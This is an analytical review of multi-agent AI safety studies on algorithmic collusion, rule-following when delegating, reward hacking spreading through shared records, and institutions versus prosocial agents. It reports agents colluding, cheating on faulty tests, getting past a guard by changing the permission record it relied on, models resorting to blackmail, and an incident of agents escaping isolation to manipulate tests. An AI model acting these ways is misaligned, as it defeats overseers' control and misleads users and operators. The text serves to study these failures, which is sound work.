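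The market comes from a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, and its costs and prices give the firms a reason to collude. One firm makes product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, and the other firm has the opposite costs. Each product's price starts at $100 and falls by $0.50 for each unit supplied. If each firm maximizes its own profit given what the other makes, it produces about 47 units of the product that costs it less to make and 27 of the other. Both products then sell for about $63, and each firm earns about $1,444 a round.

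Suppose each firm instead sells only the product it makes more cheaply and leaves the other to its rival. Each then makes 60 units, the price rises to $70, and each firm earns $1,800, while customers pay more for fewer units. Either firm could earn $2,000 in a single round by also selling 20 units in its rival's market, but the rival would probably retaliate and both would lose the benefit of the arrangement.

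The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, the agents had no rule. In the second, their instructions included a written ban on collusion, on dividing the market and on restricting output to raise prices. The third replaced the ban with monitoring and sanctions:

1. A program with fixed thresholds, and no AI model in it, checked the firms' quantities and market shares for signs of collusion.
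2. When it found them, a second program could issue a warning. If the signs persisted, it could fine the firm 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. As a last resort, it could suspend the firm from the market for a few rounds.
3. Each round, both firms received a notice with their status and advice on how to get back into good standing.

The system never changed the quantities the agents chose, except through a suspension. In Grossi and colleagues' terms, this is enforcement rather than regimentation, because collusion remained possible but became expensive.

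According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, collusion becomes unprofitable when the chance of a sanction times its cost is at least the extra profit from colluding. With Lin's figures, the extra profit is about $356 a round. A 35% fine on $1,800 is $630, so collusion stops paying if the firm expects that fine in at least 56% of the rounds in which it colludes. With a 100% fine, 20% of rounds is enough.

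Each condition had 90 runs, spread over three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs. The models were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers graded each run from 0 to 4 (severe collusion) by how far the firms specialized and how concentrated the market for each product became, compared with the competitive outcome.

| | No rule | Written ban | Monitoring and sanctions |
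|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

Sanctions lowered the average grade for all six pairs. The ban had no consistent effect. It lowered the grade for two copies of Grok-4 Fast from 3.20 to 2.40, but with two copies of GPT-5 Mini the grade rose from 2.93 to 3.60.

The sanctions had a large effect, but it is less clear that customers benefited. The monitoring program checked for specialization and concentration, which also determined the grade, and the notices advised firms to diversify. Two firms could follow that advice and get a good grade by each making a little of both products, while still keeping total output low and prices high. Total profit did fall by 16%, but fines account for some of that.

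The comparison also favoured the sanctions because the researchers tried several versions of the sanction system in pilot runs and chose one that worked well, while the ban was a single fixed text. The final results came from new runs, which guards against choosing a version that did well in the pilots by chance, but a ban with better wording might also have been more effective.

### A confidential file and two ways to protect it

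*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested a different kind of rule. In the experiment, an agent working for one organization, Alpha, has a restricted file and a task that needs a specialist. It can use a specialist inside Alpha or a more attractive one at another organization, Beta, but it may not send the file to Beta without authorization.

Using Beta's specialist was worth 10 points. Staying inside Alpha was worth 10, 8, 5 or 2 points, depending on the scenario. The agent could also ask for approval to use Beta, which was worth 9. It had up to six actions to finish. A conventional program, not an AI judge, determined whether it had broken the rule.

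Four models (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Mistral Small 4, GPT-4.1 Mini and DeepSeek V3.2) each went through the same 96 scenarios once under each treatment, giving 384 episodes per treatment.

| Treatment | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|
| No rule | 46 (12.0%) |
| Brief written rule | 27 (7.0%) |
| Detailed written rule | 0 |
| Detailed written rule plus the file's original permission | 7 (1.8%) |
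| Guard that checks a changeable record | 22 (5.7%) |
| Guard that checks original permissions | 0 |

Without a rule, the violation rate was zero when the internal option was worth 10 points and 20.8% when it was worth 2. With the detailed rule, no agent attempted a forbidden action. With the guard that checked original permissions, agents attempted a forbidden action in 51 episodes, and the guard blocked every attempt.

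The other guard also worked as designed, but it relied on a record of permissions that the agent could change through its ordinary work. All 22 violations occurred in the 96 episodes designed to expose this weakness. DeepSeek V3.2 accounted for 18 and Mistral Small 4 for the other four. The agents' instructions identified the record the guard used but did not suggest looking for a way around the guard.

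The data a guard relies on therefore needs as much protection as its rule. Here the agent could disable the check unintentionally while doing its job.

A safeguard with zero violations in 384 episodes could still have a true violation rate as high as about 1%. In a separate test that reworded the tasks without changing their substance, the detailed rule let through violations in 1.7% of episodes, while the guard that checked original permissions still had none.

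Another limitation of the delegation test is that only the planning agent makes decisions. Once it hands the file to a capable specialist, the program marks the task as complete without involving a second AI model. The results are good evidence about whether an agent follows a rule when delegating, but they provide no evidence about how several agents influence each other.

In a second experiment in the same paper, four agents did act separately. They shared 100 units of computing capacity, and the system silently cut any request above 30 to 30. When Abdullah X told the agents about the limit, some that needed less began to ask for exactly 30. Among agents instructed to maximize the welfare of the whole group, the number of such requests rose from 2 to 16 out of 256. An extra instruction to request only what the task needed reduced that number to zero. Stating a limit can thus give agents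 a number to aim for, even if the enforcement has not changed.

### Why the written rules had such different results

Agents gave up less by obeying in the delegation study than in the market. An agent that asked for approval lost one point out of ten, however unattractive the internal option became. By Lin's figures, a firm in the market that gave up collusion lost about a fifth of its profit in every round. The market's ban also appeared in the same instructions as an order to maximize profit, and the ban's own text repeated that order. Abdullah X varied how tempting the violation was, but approval was always available, so the study never tested the detailed rule when obeying meant a large loss.

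The market also ran for many rounds, so the agents could learn from experience that dividing it was profitable. Each firm's choices depended on the other's earlier choices, and collusion could develop gradually without any one decision clearly breaking the ban. The delegation task ended after at most six actions, and a single identifiable action broke the rule.

The delegation rule was also clearer. It named the forbidden act, ruled out likely excuses and stated what the agent should do instead. The market ban prohibited specializing in some products while leaving others to competitors, but even competitive firms specialize to some extent. In the example above, each firm makes 47 units of one product and 27 of the other. The ban didn't specify how much specialization was acceptable.

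Clarity is the best supported of these explanations. With the same tasks, models and payoffs, the brief rule led to 27 violations and the detailed one to none. But more detail doesn't always help. Adding the file's original permission to the detailed rule led to seven violations, and the paper doesn't establish why.

Finally, the two studies had no model in common. The choice of model clearly mattered in the market study, where the ban seemed to help one model but not another. Differences between models seem less likely to explain the whole difference in results, because the detailed delegation rule worked with all four main models and, in a smaller test of the hardest cases, with three more, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those seven models might still collude despite a ban if they ran firms in the market.

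Neither study varied repetition. One or both varied the other three factors to some degree, but neither shows which factor explains the difference between the results, because the studies also used different tasks. A fairer test would give the market agents a precise rule, such as a minimum output of each product, or have the delegation agents repeat their task for fifty rounds while keeping notes on which actions were rewarded.

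Both studies changed the enforcement and what the agents knew at the same time. The market agents under sanctions received regular notices about their conduct, and the agents under a guard read different instructions from the agents with only a written rule. So we can't tell from the results how much of the benefit came from the power to fine or block.

### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

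*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on repetition, from an experiment where cooperation was the desired outcome. Six AI models played four games in which each player does better by being selfish but everyone does better if all cooperate. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma. In the paper's version, two players who cooperate get 2 points each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing.

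The researchers told the models to maximize their own points. In a single game with no further arrangements, the newer models defected almost every time. The researchers then added arrangements that make cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish player:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again, so each can punish the other for defecting.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round but can see how a new partner behaved before.
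- **A mediator.** Players can let a third party choose for them. It might cooperate on their behalf if both have delegated to it, and defect if only one has. A player who refuses to delegate then gets at most 1 point, compared with 2 if both delegate.
- **A contract.** Players agree on payments that depend on what they do. If a defector has to pay the other player 2 points, defecting against a cooperator brings only 1 point, while cooperating brings 2.

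The models themselves wrote the proposals for mediators and contracts and voted on them. In theory, full cooperation can be stable under every type of arrangement, but the results differed widely. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that score well gradually replace those that score badly.

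| Arrangement | All six models mixed | After better-scoring models take over |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, with the records of earlier partners too | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Reputation did worst partly because, in two of the four games, most models defected in 50% to 100% of first rounds, before anyone had a record. The models also cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record, so cooperating brought them little benefit. The models expressed concern about the other player's intentions in 58% of their written reasoning. Giving them more information made the results worse, perhaps because they struggled with long histories.

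Mediators and contracts remove much of this guesswork, but both need something outside the agents that everyone trusts. In the experiment, software carried out each mediator's plan and each payment automatically, but companies would have to build that part. Weaker models also benefited less. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, averaged only 0.24 with a mediator because it often failed to delegate.

These results support the idea that repetition mattered in the market, because collusion is a form of cooperation and playing repeatedly raised the score from 0.07 to 0.59 without any agreement or outside authority. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their arrangements could help agents collude. The kind of contract that rewards two delivery agents for sharing a road could also reward two sellers for keeping prices high, so whoever enforces contracts has to be able to refuse some of them.

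### Cheating that spreads

Agents also learn from what they see other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents, most running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. *Reward hacking* means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the work properly.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Agents had instructions not to write code to suit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the problem. In teams, agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' code, usually labelled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if not.

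Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time, but in teams 33% cheated in the first round, before the record had any entries. Vaid traced the higher rate to one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Once an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

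Rejecting the cheat only partly deterred other agents from copying it. When the record included a notice that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater, 68% of agents still copied the cheat, down from 96%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, still cheated.

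Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may treat an "accepted" label as permission, and they often cited it in their written reasoning. The record also shows a method that works, which is useful when every honest solution fails. Rejecting a cheat removes the permission but leaves the method visible. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might therefore work better than labelling them, but Vaid did not test this.

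Warnings from honest agents sharply reduced cheating if they came early enough. With one unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After one warning in the team chat, 12 did, and after two warnings, only 2 did. When the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning. A warning in the record itself, rather than in the team chat, made almost no difference.

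The cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheats among the other agents rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, it rose to 12%. But all 3,055 agents followed the rule when the networks moved on to a second problem. Cheating carried over to a new problem mainly within a single conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not.

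Not every model was susceptible. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Claude models are not necessarily safer in general, however. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

These experiments complicate the explanation based on clarity, because every agent had an explicit rule against the cheat, and the rule failed as soon as the shared record showed that breaking it was advantageous. The experiments also show a risk of coordination layers. A shared record prevents duplicated work, but it can also spread one agent's bad solution to all the others. It is unclear how often this happens outside the laboratory, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and every problem had a test that no honest solution could pass.

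### One cooperative agent among four others

Good behaviour can spread in a similar way. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained one agent to argue for cooperation and put it in a team with four untrained copies of the same small model, Qwen3-14B. The team played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against another team. Before each round, the members discussed what to do and then voted.

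Teams cooperated in 24.8% of rounds with no trained agent, 62.2% with one, and 95.6% with five. Training on general reasoning examples had no such effect, so the improvement came from the arguments the trained agents had learned to make.

The trained agent also has a vote, which might account for part of the change. The researchers tested this by letting it announce its vote without giving reasons, and cooperation was 38%. So of the increase of about 37 percentage points, roughly 13 came from its vote and unexplained recommendation, and the other 24 from its arguments.

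Some of the trained agent's effect persisted after it was removed. In teams that had reached stable cooperation with one trained member, the cooperation rate fell from 92.6% to 64.3% after the researchers replaced that member with an untrained one. The remaining agents could still see the results of earlier rounds, however, so they may have been continuing what had worked.

One agent had much less influence when it couldn't address everyone at once. In a simulation where 100 agents met in pairs to trade food, untrained agents began to trade more successfully with each other only when trained agents made up half the population. By then, trained agents had replaced many of the agents a designer hoped to influence.

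The same method can also spread selfishness. When Hsing and colleagues trained an agent to argue for defection and put it among copies of another model, Llama-3.1-8B, cooperation fell from 62% to 13%. A designer who relies on persuasion must therefore consider who else can join the discussion. In Vaid's experiments, an honest agent's warning had an effect and a cheater's message endorsing its own cheat did not, but those agents had a written rule to appeal to.

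### A thousand agents on one proof

Companies that run large teams of agents combine several of these safeguards. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic had 1,000 agents write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took them 28.7 hours.

A lead agent split up the work and assigned it to 999 helpers. In the terms used here, it was an arbiter that relied on the helpers to obey it. The agents used a shared database as a registry, where they claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work. In an earlier project, agents had failed to work together because they lost track of what the others had done.

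Each agent had its own copy of the files and its own isolated virtual machine without internet access. A classifier judged whether each command and file edit was acceptable before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the agents' actions afterwards. A grader checked proofs submitted to the shared version of the files.

Giving each agent a separate machine eliminated conflicts over computing resources. When 100 agents shared a single computer, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because the agents used up its memory, storage or processing power. An arbiter could have rationed these resources, but separate machines were simpler.

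This was one successful run, so it can't show how much each safeguard contributed. The conditions were also favourable, because all the agents ran the same model and worked for one owner towards one goal, and a computer could check every step of the proof. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with clear requests and results, but struggle to treat each other as peers with their own goals.

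*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on everyday tasks such as sharing a budget or placing a group food order. In all four simulated settings, groups did worse when each person had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Appointing a leader and stating priorities clearly helped when agents shared a budget. For some failed food orders, an enforced rule that blocked agents from ordering until they had read their messages rescued more orders than simply running the task again.

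### What final violation counts hide

The detailed written rule and the better guard in the delegation study both ended with no violations, but the numbers behind that result differ.

| Episodes out of 384 | Detailed written rule | Guard that checks original permissions | Guard that checks a changeable record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent attempted a forbidden action | 0 | 51 | 46 |
| Guard blocked an attempt | No guard | 51 | 32 |
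| Agent then finished the task safely | No guard | 44 | 22 |
| Violation | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| Task completed without a violation | 365 | 367 | 358 |

Judging by their attempts, agents might have broken the rule in 51 episodes, or about 13%, if the better guard had been out of service. With only the written rule, nothing would stop an agent that misread or ignored it. The obvious design is to use both, but none of the six treatments combined the full written rule with a guard.

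The violation count does not show how much work was lost to blocking. A guard that ended the task after any forbidden attempt would also have had no violations, but none of the 51 tasks would have been completed. This guard blocked the action and let the agent try something else, and 44 of the 51 tasks still finished safely.

Letting an agent try again is safe only if the guard is sound. With the guard that relied on a changeable record, 8 of the 32 agents that it blocked later broke the rule. In the other 14 episodes with a violation, the guard blocked nothing, so there would have been no sign of these violations in a log of blocked actions.

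Written rules can also make agents too cautious. The detailed rule told agents to use the internal specialist whenever that was allowed, even if approval would have earned more points. Agents with that rule finished almost as many tasks as those with the better guard, but they scored lower on average, with 6.2 points compared with 6.8. Abdullah X treats these scores as secondary because they include penalties the researcher chose, such as one for asking for approval.

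In the market, the low rate of severe collusion under sanctions depended on constant correction. The system issued 303 warnings and 427 fines over 90 runs, and only nine runs needed no action. The agents kept trying to divide the market, so collusion would probably return if an operator looked only at the final rate and switched off the fines.

Vaid's reviewer let through 1 cheat in 172, so it would look almost perfect by the usual count. That count would not include the 59 agents that read the cheats and then cheated too.

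## Whether outside rules can be enough

Fines restrained the firms in the simulated market, but the agents kept trying to collude. Someone who trusts outside rules could accept this, because an agent's wishes do no harm if the institution stops it from acting on them. A sceptic would reply that the institution will always fail to prevent some harm, so the wishes still matter. Experiments alone can't settle this, since a better monitor or a larger fine might have prevented any particular failure, so researchers have also argued from first principles.

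### The argument from hidden values

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the thinking behind their market experiment in a companion paper with Pierucci as first author. They call the approach *Institutional AI*, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Training does not fully determine an agent's goals. In one experiment they cite, a program learned a game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end. When researchers moved the coin, the program ignored it and still headed for the end.
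2. An agent's safety rules can give way when they stand between it and its goals. In simulated workplaces, leading models sometimes resorted to blackmail while acknowledging that this broke the rules.
3. Tests cannot reliably reveal such goals, because a capable model may recognise a test and behave well until it is over.
4. Agents that are safe individually can still drift into harmful arrangements, such as collusion.
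5. Safety therefore has to rest on something outside the agents that monitors their actions, judges whether they broke a rule and makes violations costly.

Suppose an action is worth u to an agent and the institution attaches a sanction S to it, leaving the agent with u − S. If S exceeds the most that any agent could gain by breaking the rule, no agent benefits from breaking it on its own. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that compliance is then the best choice, whatever the agent values.

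That is hard to reconcile with their claim that nobody can be sure of an agent's goals. To set S, a designer has to know how much the agent gains from a violation and loses from the sanction, and both depend on its goals. An agent that has come to care only about finishing tasks quickly might accept any fine. Suspension, the last resort in their market experiment, is a better answer because almost any goal requires the ability to act.

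Another answer is to hold the owner responsible, as Reid and colleagues recommend. Törnberg (2026) adds in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that sanctions on agents are harder to enforce because owners can copy or replace the agents, or run them under new identities. But an owner who keeps paying fines has a reason to retrain the agent, so the outside rule would work partly by changing the agent itself.

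Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also argue that institutions are easier to verify than agents. Verifying a population of agents requires checking each agent and each pair, since two safe agents can be unsafe together. For 1,000 agents, that means 1,000 individual checks and 499,500 pair checks. Verifying an institution requires checking its rules once and monitoring the 1,000 agents while they run.

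This count understates the institution's work, because much of the work of checking pairs moves into the monitor instead of disappearing. Collusion shows up only when someone compares several agents' behaviour, so a monitor that looked at them one at a time would miss it. Whether the sanctions are large enough also depends on what the agents can gain together, which may change whenever a new one joins.

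Even if all the premises about hidden values are true, they show only that an agent's values may fail. That is a good reason not to rely on values alone, but not to conclude that they add nothing. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, whose work Institutional AI builds on, draw this more moderate conclusion in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They worry that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a network of narrower agents that combine their skills. No developer could then test it as a single system.

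They propose a controlled market for agents with four layers of defence: the market's own rules, minimum standards for each agent, live monitoring and outside regulation. Under one market rule, agents would pay for damage to shared resources. An agent that filled a shared database with text 95% redundant with existing entries would pay a high fee, because the extra text makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone else. But the minimum standards also require each agent to be aligned individually, whereas Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues would let agents keep any goals as long as they don't benefit from misconduct.

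### Whether the institution can see what it must punish

An institution can punish only the violations it detects. The less often it detects them, the larger the fine has to be to deter them, and if it never detects any, no fine is large enough.

Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to learn where any fixed threshold is and stay just below it, for example by spacing out transactions to avoid an automatic halt. They recommend measures that change over time and triggers that stay secret, as in a financial audit. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues prefer a public document that sets out every rule and penalty, so that agents can predict the consequences and outsiders can check the system.

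Secrecy and accountability are compatible up to a point. A tax office can publish the tax code without publishing its list of planned audits. But an agent's owner cannot properly contest a penalty without knowing what triggered it, so accountability falls as secrecy increases.

Outside rules also need reliable evidence to work. In Abdullah X's delegation study, agents sometimes got past a guard because it relied on records they could change.

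Törnberg describes a much larger failure. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests were supposed to work in isolation but found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and organized attempts to manipulate the tests. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information about how the tests worked.

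Törnberg sees the incident as a reason to design better institutions, but it equally supports building safety into each agent. The isolation was itself an outside rule, and it failed because of a channel its designers had apparently overlooked. Agents more disposed to respect the rule would have been a second safeguard.

### Who governs the institution

If nobody can verify an AI agent's values, nobody can verify the values of an AI system that enforces the rules either. Tomašev and colleagues suggest "AI judges" to decide whether an agent has fulfilled a complicated contract, and note that the judges would themselves need protection from manipulation. A fixed program avoids this problem but can judge only simple matters, such as quantities and market shares. People can judge more, but agents may act too fast for them, and a capable group of agents could overwhelm or mislead them.

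Enforcement also needs some central infrastructure, which powerful people or the agents themselves could capture and use to switch off the safeguards or turn them against others. Tomašev and colleagues want several independent overseers with the power to investigate and intervene. Törnberg adds written reasons for each decision and independent appeals, but concedes that promoting overseers for past performance can concentrate power among those already established.

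Adding overseers doesn't end the regress, because each one needs another. Human institutions have the same problem, yet courts function without a perfect final authority because several imperfect bodies check each other. This is a reasonable answer to the regress unless the bodies share a cause of failure, such as reliance on the same AI model.

### Effort that nobody can observe

The case against relying on institutions also starts from the limits of what a rule can detect. In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) use these limits to argue for prosocial agents. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that devises rules under which selfish participants produce good results. According to Huang and colleagues, no such rules can secure the best result if they cannot distinguish between situations that call for different actions.

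Hidden effort is the simplest case. Suppose two companies' agents build a piece of software together. Each can test its part thoroughly, which takes effort it values at 3 and gives each of the two agents a benefit worth 2. A contract can require both to deliver their parts, but nobody can prove how thoroughly either agent tested.

| | B tests | B does not test |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −1, B gets 2 |
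| A does not test | A gets 2, B gets −1 | Both get 0 |

Agents A and B each gain 1 by skipping the testing, whatever the other does. Two selfish agents therefore both skip it and get 0 each, although they would get 1 each if both tested. A fine of more than 1 for skipping the tests would solve the problem if anyone could prove that an agent had skipped them. A payment that depends only on delivery would not, because an agent receives it whether or not it tests.

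Suppose each agent maximises u + λW, where u is its own payoff, W is the total for both agents, and λ is the weight it gives to that total. Testing lowers u by 1 and raises W by 1, because the two agents together gain 4 from it and the tester gives up 3. This changes the tester's score by λ − 1, so an agent tests if λ is greater than 1. Because W already includes the agent's own payoff, λ greater than 1 means the agent gives the other agent's payoff more than half the weight it gives its own.

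A contract based on the quality of the finished software might also work if everyone can measure that quality, even if nobody can observe the testing. It could make each agent pay 2 to a third party unless the software is as good as two thorough tests would make it. If B tests, A then gets 1 by testing and 0 by not testing, so A has a reason to test too. Nobody has to establish who was careless. The contract would be unfair if bugs had other causes, and of little use if they took years to appear. But for hidden effort to defeat every rule, the effects of that effort must also be hard to prove.

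### The theorem and its assumption

In the general version, a mechanism can detect only which *cell* the world is in, where a cell is a set of states that the mechanism cannot tell apart. A cell is *incontractible* if no single combination of actions is best in all of its states. For example, a rule for the website might be unable to tell an ordinary day, when nine servers are best, from the day before a sale, when thirteen are. A cell containing both days is incontractible because no fixed number of servers is best on both.

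Huang and colleagues define the *cooperation gap* as the highest possible total welfare minus the welfare that selfish agents reach under the mechanism, averaged over all states. They assume the agents settle in a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing its own action alone. If there are several equilibria, they use the best one, which makes the gap as small as possible. Their theorem is that the gap is greater than zero for every available mechanism.

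The proof depends on an assumption called *strict incontractibility*: under any available mechanism, some states with positive probability have no best outcome that is an equilibrium. In those states, selfish agents must fall short of the best outcome. In all other states, they can at most match it, so their average result is below the best possible.

So the assumption contains nearly all of the conclusion. It doesn't follow from incontractible cells alone, because selfish agents may happen to want the right action in each state. If both agents know about the sale and both profit from it, they may choose thirteen servers even if no rule mentions sales.

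The more informative results are in the appendix, where Huang and colleagues derive the assumption from simpler conditions. One is that an agent can break its side of a deal without changing any fact the mechanism can prove. The agent then gets the same fine or reward whether or not it keeps the deal, as in the software example, so neither can outweigh the temptation. Another is that fines are capped below the temptation.

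Rules cannot prevent misconduct that enforcers cannot prove or cannot punish enough. This is true and important, but narrower than the paper's title suggests. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not apply where contracts can cover everything, or where there is no limit on payments tied to the right outcome.

The theorem also gives little idea of how large the gap is. Its guaranteed minimum is the probability of the rarest state times the smallest loss from missing the best outcome. With a million equally likely states and a smallest loss of 1, that minimum is one-millionth.

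In 1999, Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole questioned the importance of incomplete contracts. They argued that parties need not describe every event in advance if they can foresee the possible payoffs and commit not to renegotiate, because the contract can then refer to payoffs instead of events. Huang and colleagues reply that other economists have contested these assumptions, because people have limited foresight and real situations are complex. Their point about foresight is fair, but commitment may be easier for AI agents than for people, since software can carry out a contract that neither side can change.

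### What the simulations add

Huang and colleagues tested five AI models, including GPT-5.4 and the older GPT-4o, in 27,000 one-off games. Two copies of the same model played either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, in which cooperating is the best choice only if the other player cooperates too. In the harder version of each game, the players also chose how much effort to make, and contracts could not depend on that effort because it was unobservable.

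The researchers told some agents to maximise their own payoff and others to maximise the group's, and gave the rest neither instruction. The agents had either no contract, an unenforced contract, or one that a program enforced. The table shows how often the agents reached the best total outcome in the harder version, averaged over the five models.

| Game and contract | Told to be selfish | Neither instruction | Told to be prosocial |
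|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, none | 0.0% | 9.2% | 99.5% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, unenforced | 10.4% | 88.7% | 100.0% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, enforced | 38.9% | 87.3% | 99.9% |
| Stag hunt, none | 15.1% | 28.1% | 100.0% |
| Stag hunt, unenforced | 16.7% | 94.4% | 99.5% |
| Stag hunt, enforced | 32.1% | 82.4% | 97.7% |

As the theory predicts, the selfish agents under enforced contracts chose the cooperative action in 82% of prisoner's dilemmas and 98% of stag hunts, but often withheld the effort that nobody could check. In the simpler version without hidden effort, the gap between selfish and prosocial agents under enforced contracts shrank from 60 percentage points or more to 16, which was too small to distinguish from chance. CoopEval is consistent with this, since its contracts could cover every move and worked well.

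The near-perfect scores of the prosocial agents are less informative, because the researchers told these agents to maximise the group's payoff and then scored them on it. The result mainly shows that the models followed instructions.

The agents with neither instruction seldom reached the best outcome without a contract, but did so more than 80% of the time with one, even if nobody enforced it. Enforcement cannot explain this, so the agents must have been willing to keep an agreement they had negotiated. This supports the view that dispositions matter, but also suggests that ordinary models may already have much of the disposition they need once they have made a deal.

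Huang and colleagues estimated λ for each model from simple games without contracts. GPT-4o scored at least 4.1, while the other four scored at or near zero, which would make them purely selfish. But some of those same models made the hidden effort in most games after agreeing to do so. A model's λ may therefore reflect its behavior in one setting rather than a fixed trait.

Contracts did worse in 900 longer simulations, where groups of agents fished from a shared pond whose stock regrew each month. Moving from the least to the most prosocial of six settings raised the total catch by about 120 units and kept the fishery going about four months longer. Unenforced contracts raised the catch by about 30 units. Enforced contracts did not raise it, and when regrowth was predictable they lowered it by about 28 units.

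The agents had written catch limits far below what the pond could sustain, and they renegotiated in only 12% of the rounds in which a contract was clearly wasteful. With predictable regrowth, they could have written an ideal contract, so this is not the failure that the theorem describes. Better drafting might fix it without any change in the agents' values.

### Exploitation and trust

In the software example, a prosocial agent with λ = 2 tests its part whatever its partner does. A selfish partner then gets 2, and the prosocial agent loses 1. If a share q of potential partners is prosocial, a prosocial agent earns 2q − 1 on average and a selfish one earns 2q. The selfish agent earns 1 more whatever the value of q, so an owner who cares only about returns has a reason to switch to a selfish agent. If fewer than half of the partners are prosocial, a prosocial agent earns less on average than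 it would if every agent, including itself, were selfish.

Huang and colleagues admit that a single selfish agent can make cooperation collapse, and that prosocial agents can be exploited unless others can verify them. They suggest that agents could inspect each other's source code before working together. If the check were reliable, prosocial agents could deal only with each other and earn a payoff of 1 each, leaving selfish agents with 0.

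But such checks need shared infrastructure, such as certificates and a way to exclude cheats, so the case for prosocial agents depends on an institution. It also depends on confirming an agent's values, which Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues believe nobody can do. In the experiments, prosociality was just a line in the agent's instructions. A partner could read that stated rule, but this would not show whether the agent will follow it.

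Even when all the agents care about one another, that doesn't settle every conflict. When two discs meet head-on, their shared goal of avoiding a collision doesn't determine which side each should take. Huang and colleagues prove that sufficiently prosocial agents can sustain the best outcome, but they assume that the agents have the information to identify it. They also cite research in which altruism made outcomes worse in congestion games, such as drivers choosing between busy roads. They set this research aside because those games have no fixed cooperative action, but many conflicts between software agents don't have one either.

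### The end-to-end argument

Computer scientists faced a similar choice about where to put safeguards when they built early networks. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1981), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, considered which functions belong in a network and which belong in the computers at either end. Their argument has three steps:

1. Some functions depend on knowledge that only the programs at the ends have.
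2. The network therefore cannot provide these functions completely.
3. The ends have to provide them anyway, so a partial version in the network is worth having only if it improves performance enough to justify its cost.

The standard example is copying a file from one computer to another. Errors can occur on the line, in a router, or when either computer reads or writes its disk. Even a network that delivered every message perfectly would not prevent the disk errors. The receiving computer therefore has to check the finished copy against the original, usually by comparing a short number calculated from the contents, and request the file again if they differ.

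Partial help can still be very valuable. Suppose a file travels in 10,000 pieces, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of damage. The chance that every piece arrives intact is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000, so the final check would almost always fail. If the network reduced the damage to one piece in a million, 99% of copies would arrive intact on the first attempt, though the final check would still be necessary to catch the rest.

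For AI, the agents are the ends and the coordination layer is the network. An agent about to delete a file may be the only part of the system that has the reason for the deletion, and so the only part that can judge whether it is safe. Safety inside each agent would then be essential, and the layer would be a useful extra that catches common mistakes with little effort. Drone traffic partly follows this pattern, since only the company that flies a drone needs to know how it flies.

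The analogy weakens when the ends are untrustworthy. Both computers in a file transfer are supposed to produce a correct copy, but an agent that gains from a conflict has no reason to check for it. Rickard, in *The End-to-End Principle in System Design*, notes that Clark returned to the subject in 2000, when the internet included spammers and others who might not care about other users' interests. If one end is hostile, either the end that would be harmed, such as the receiver of spam, or something between the two has to do the check.

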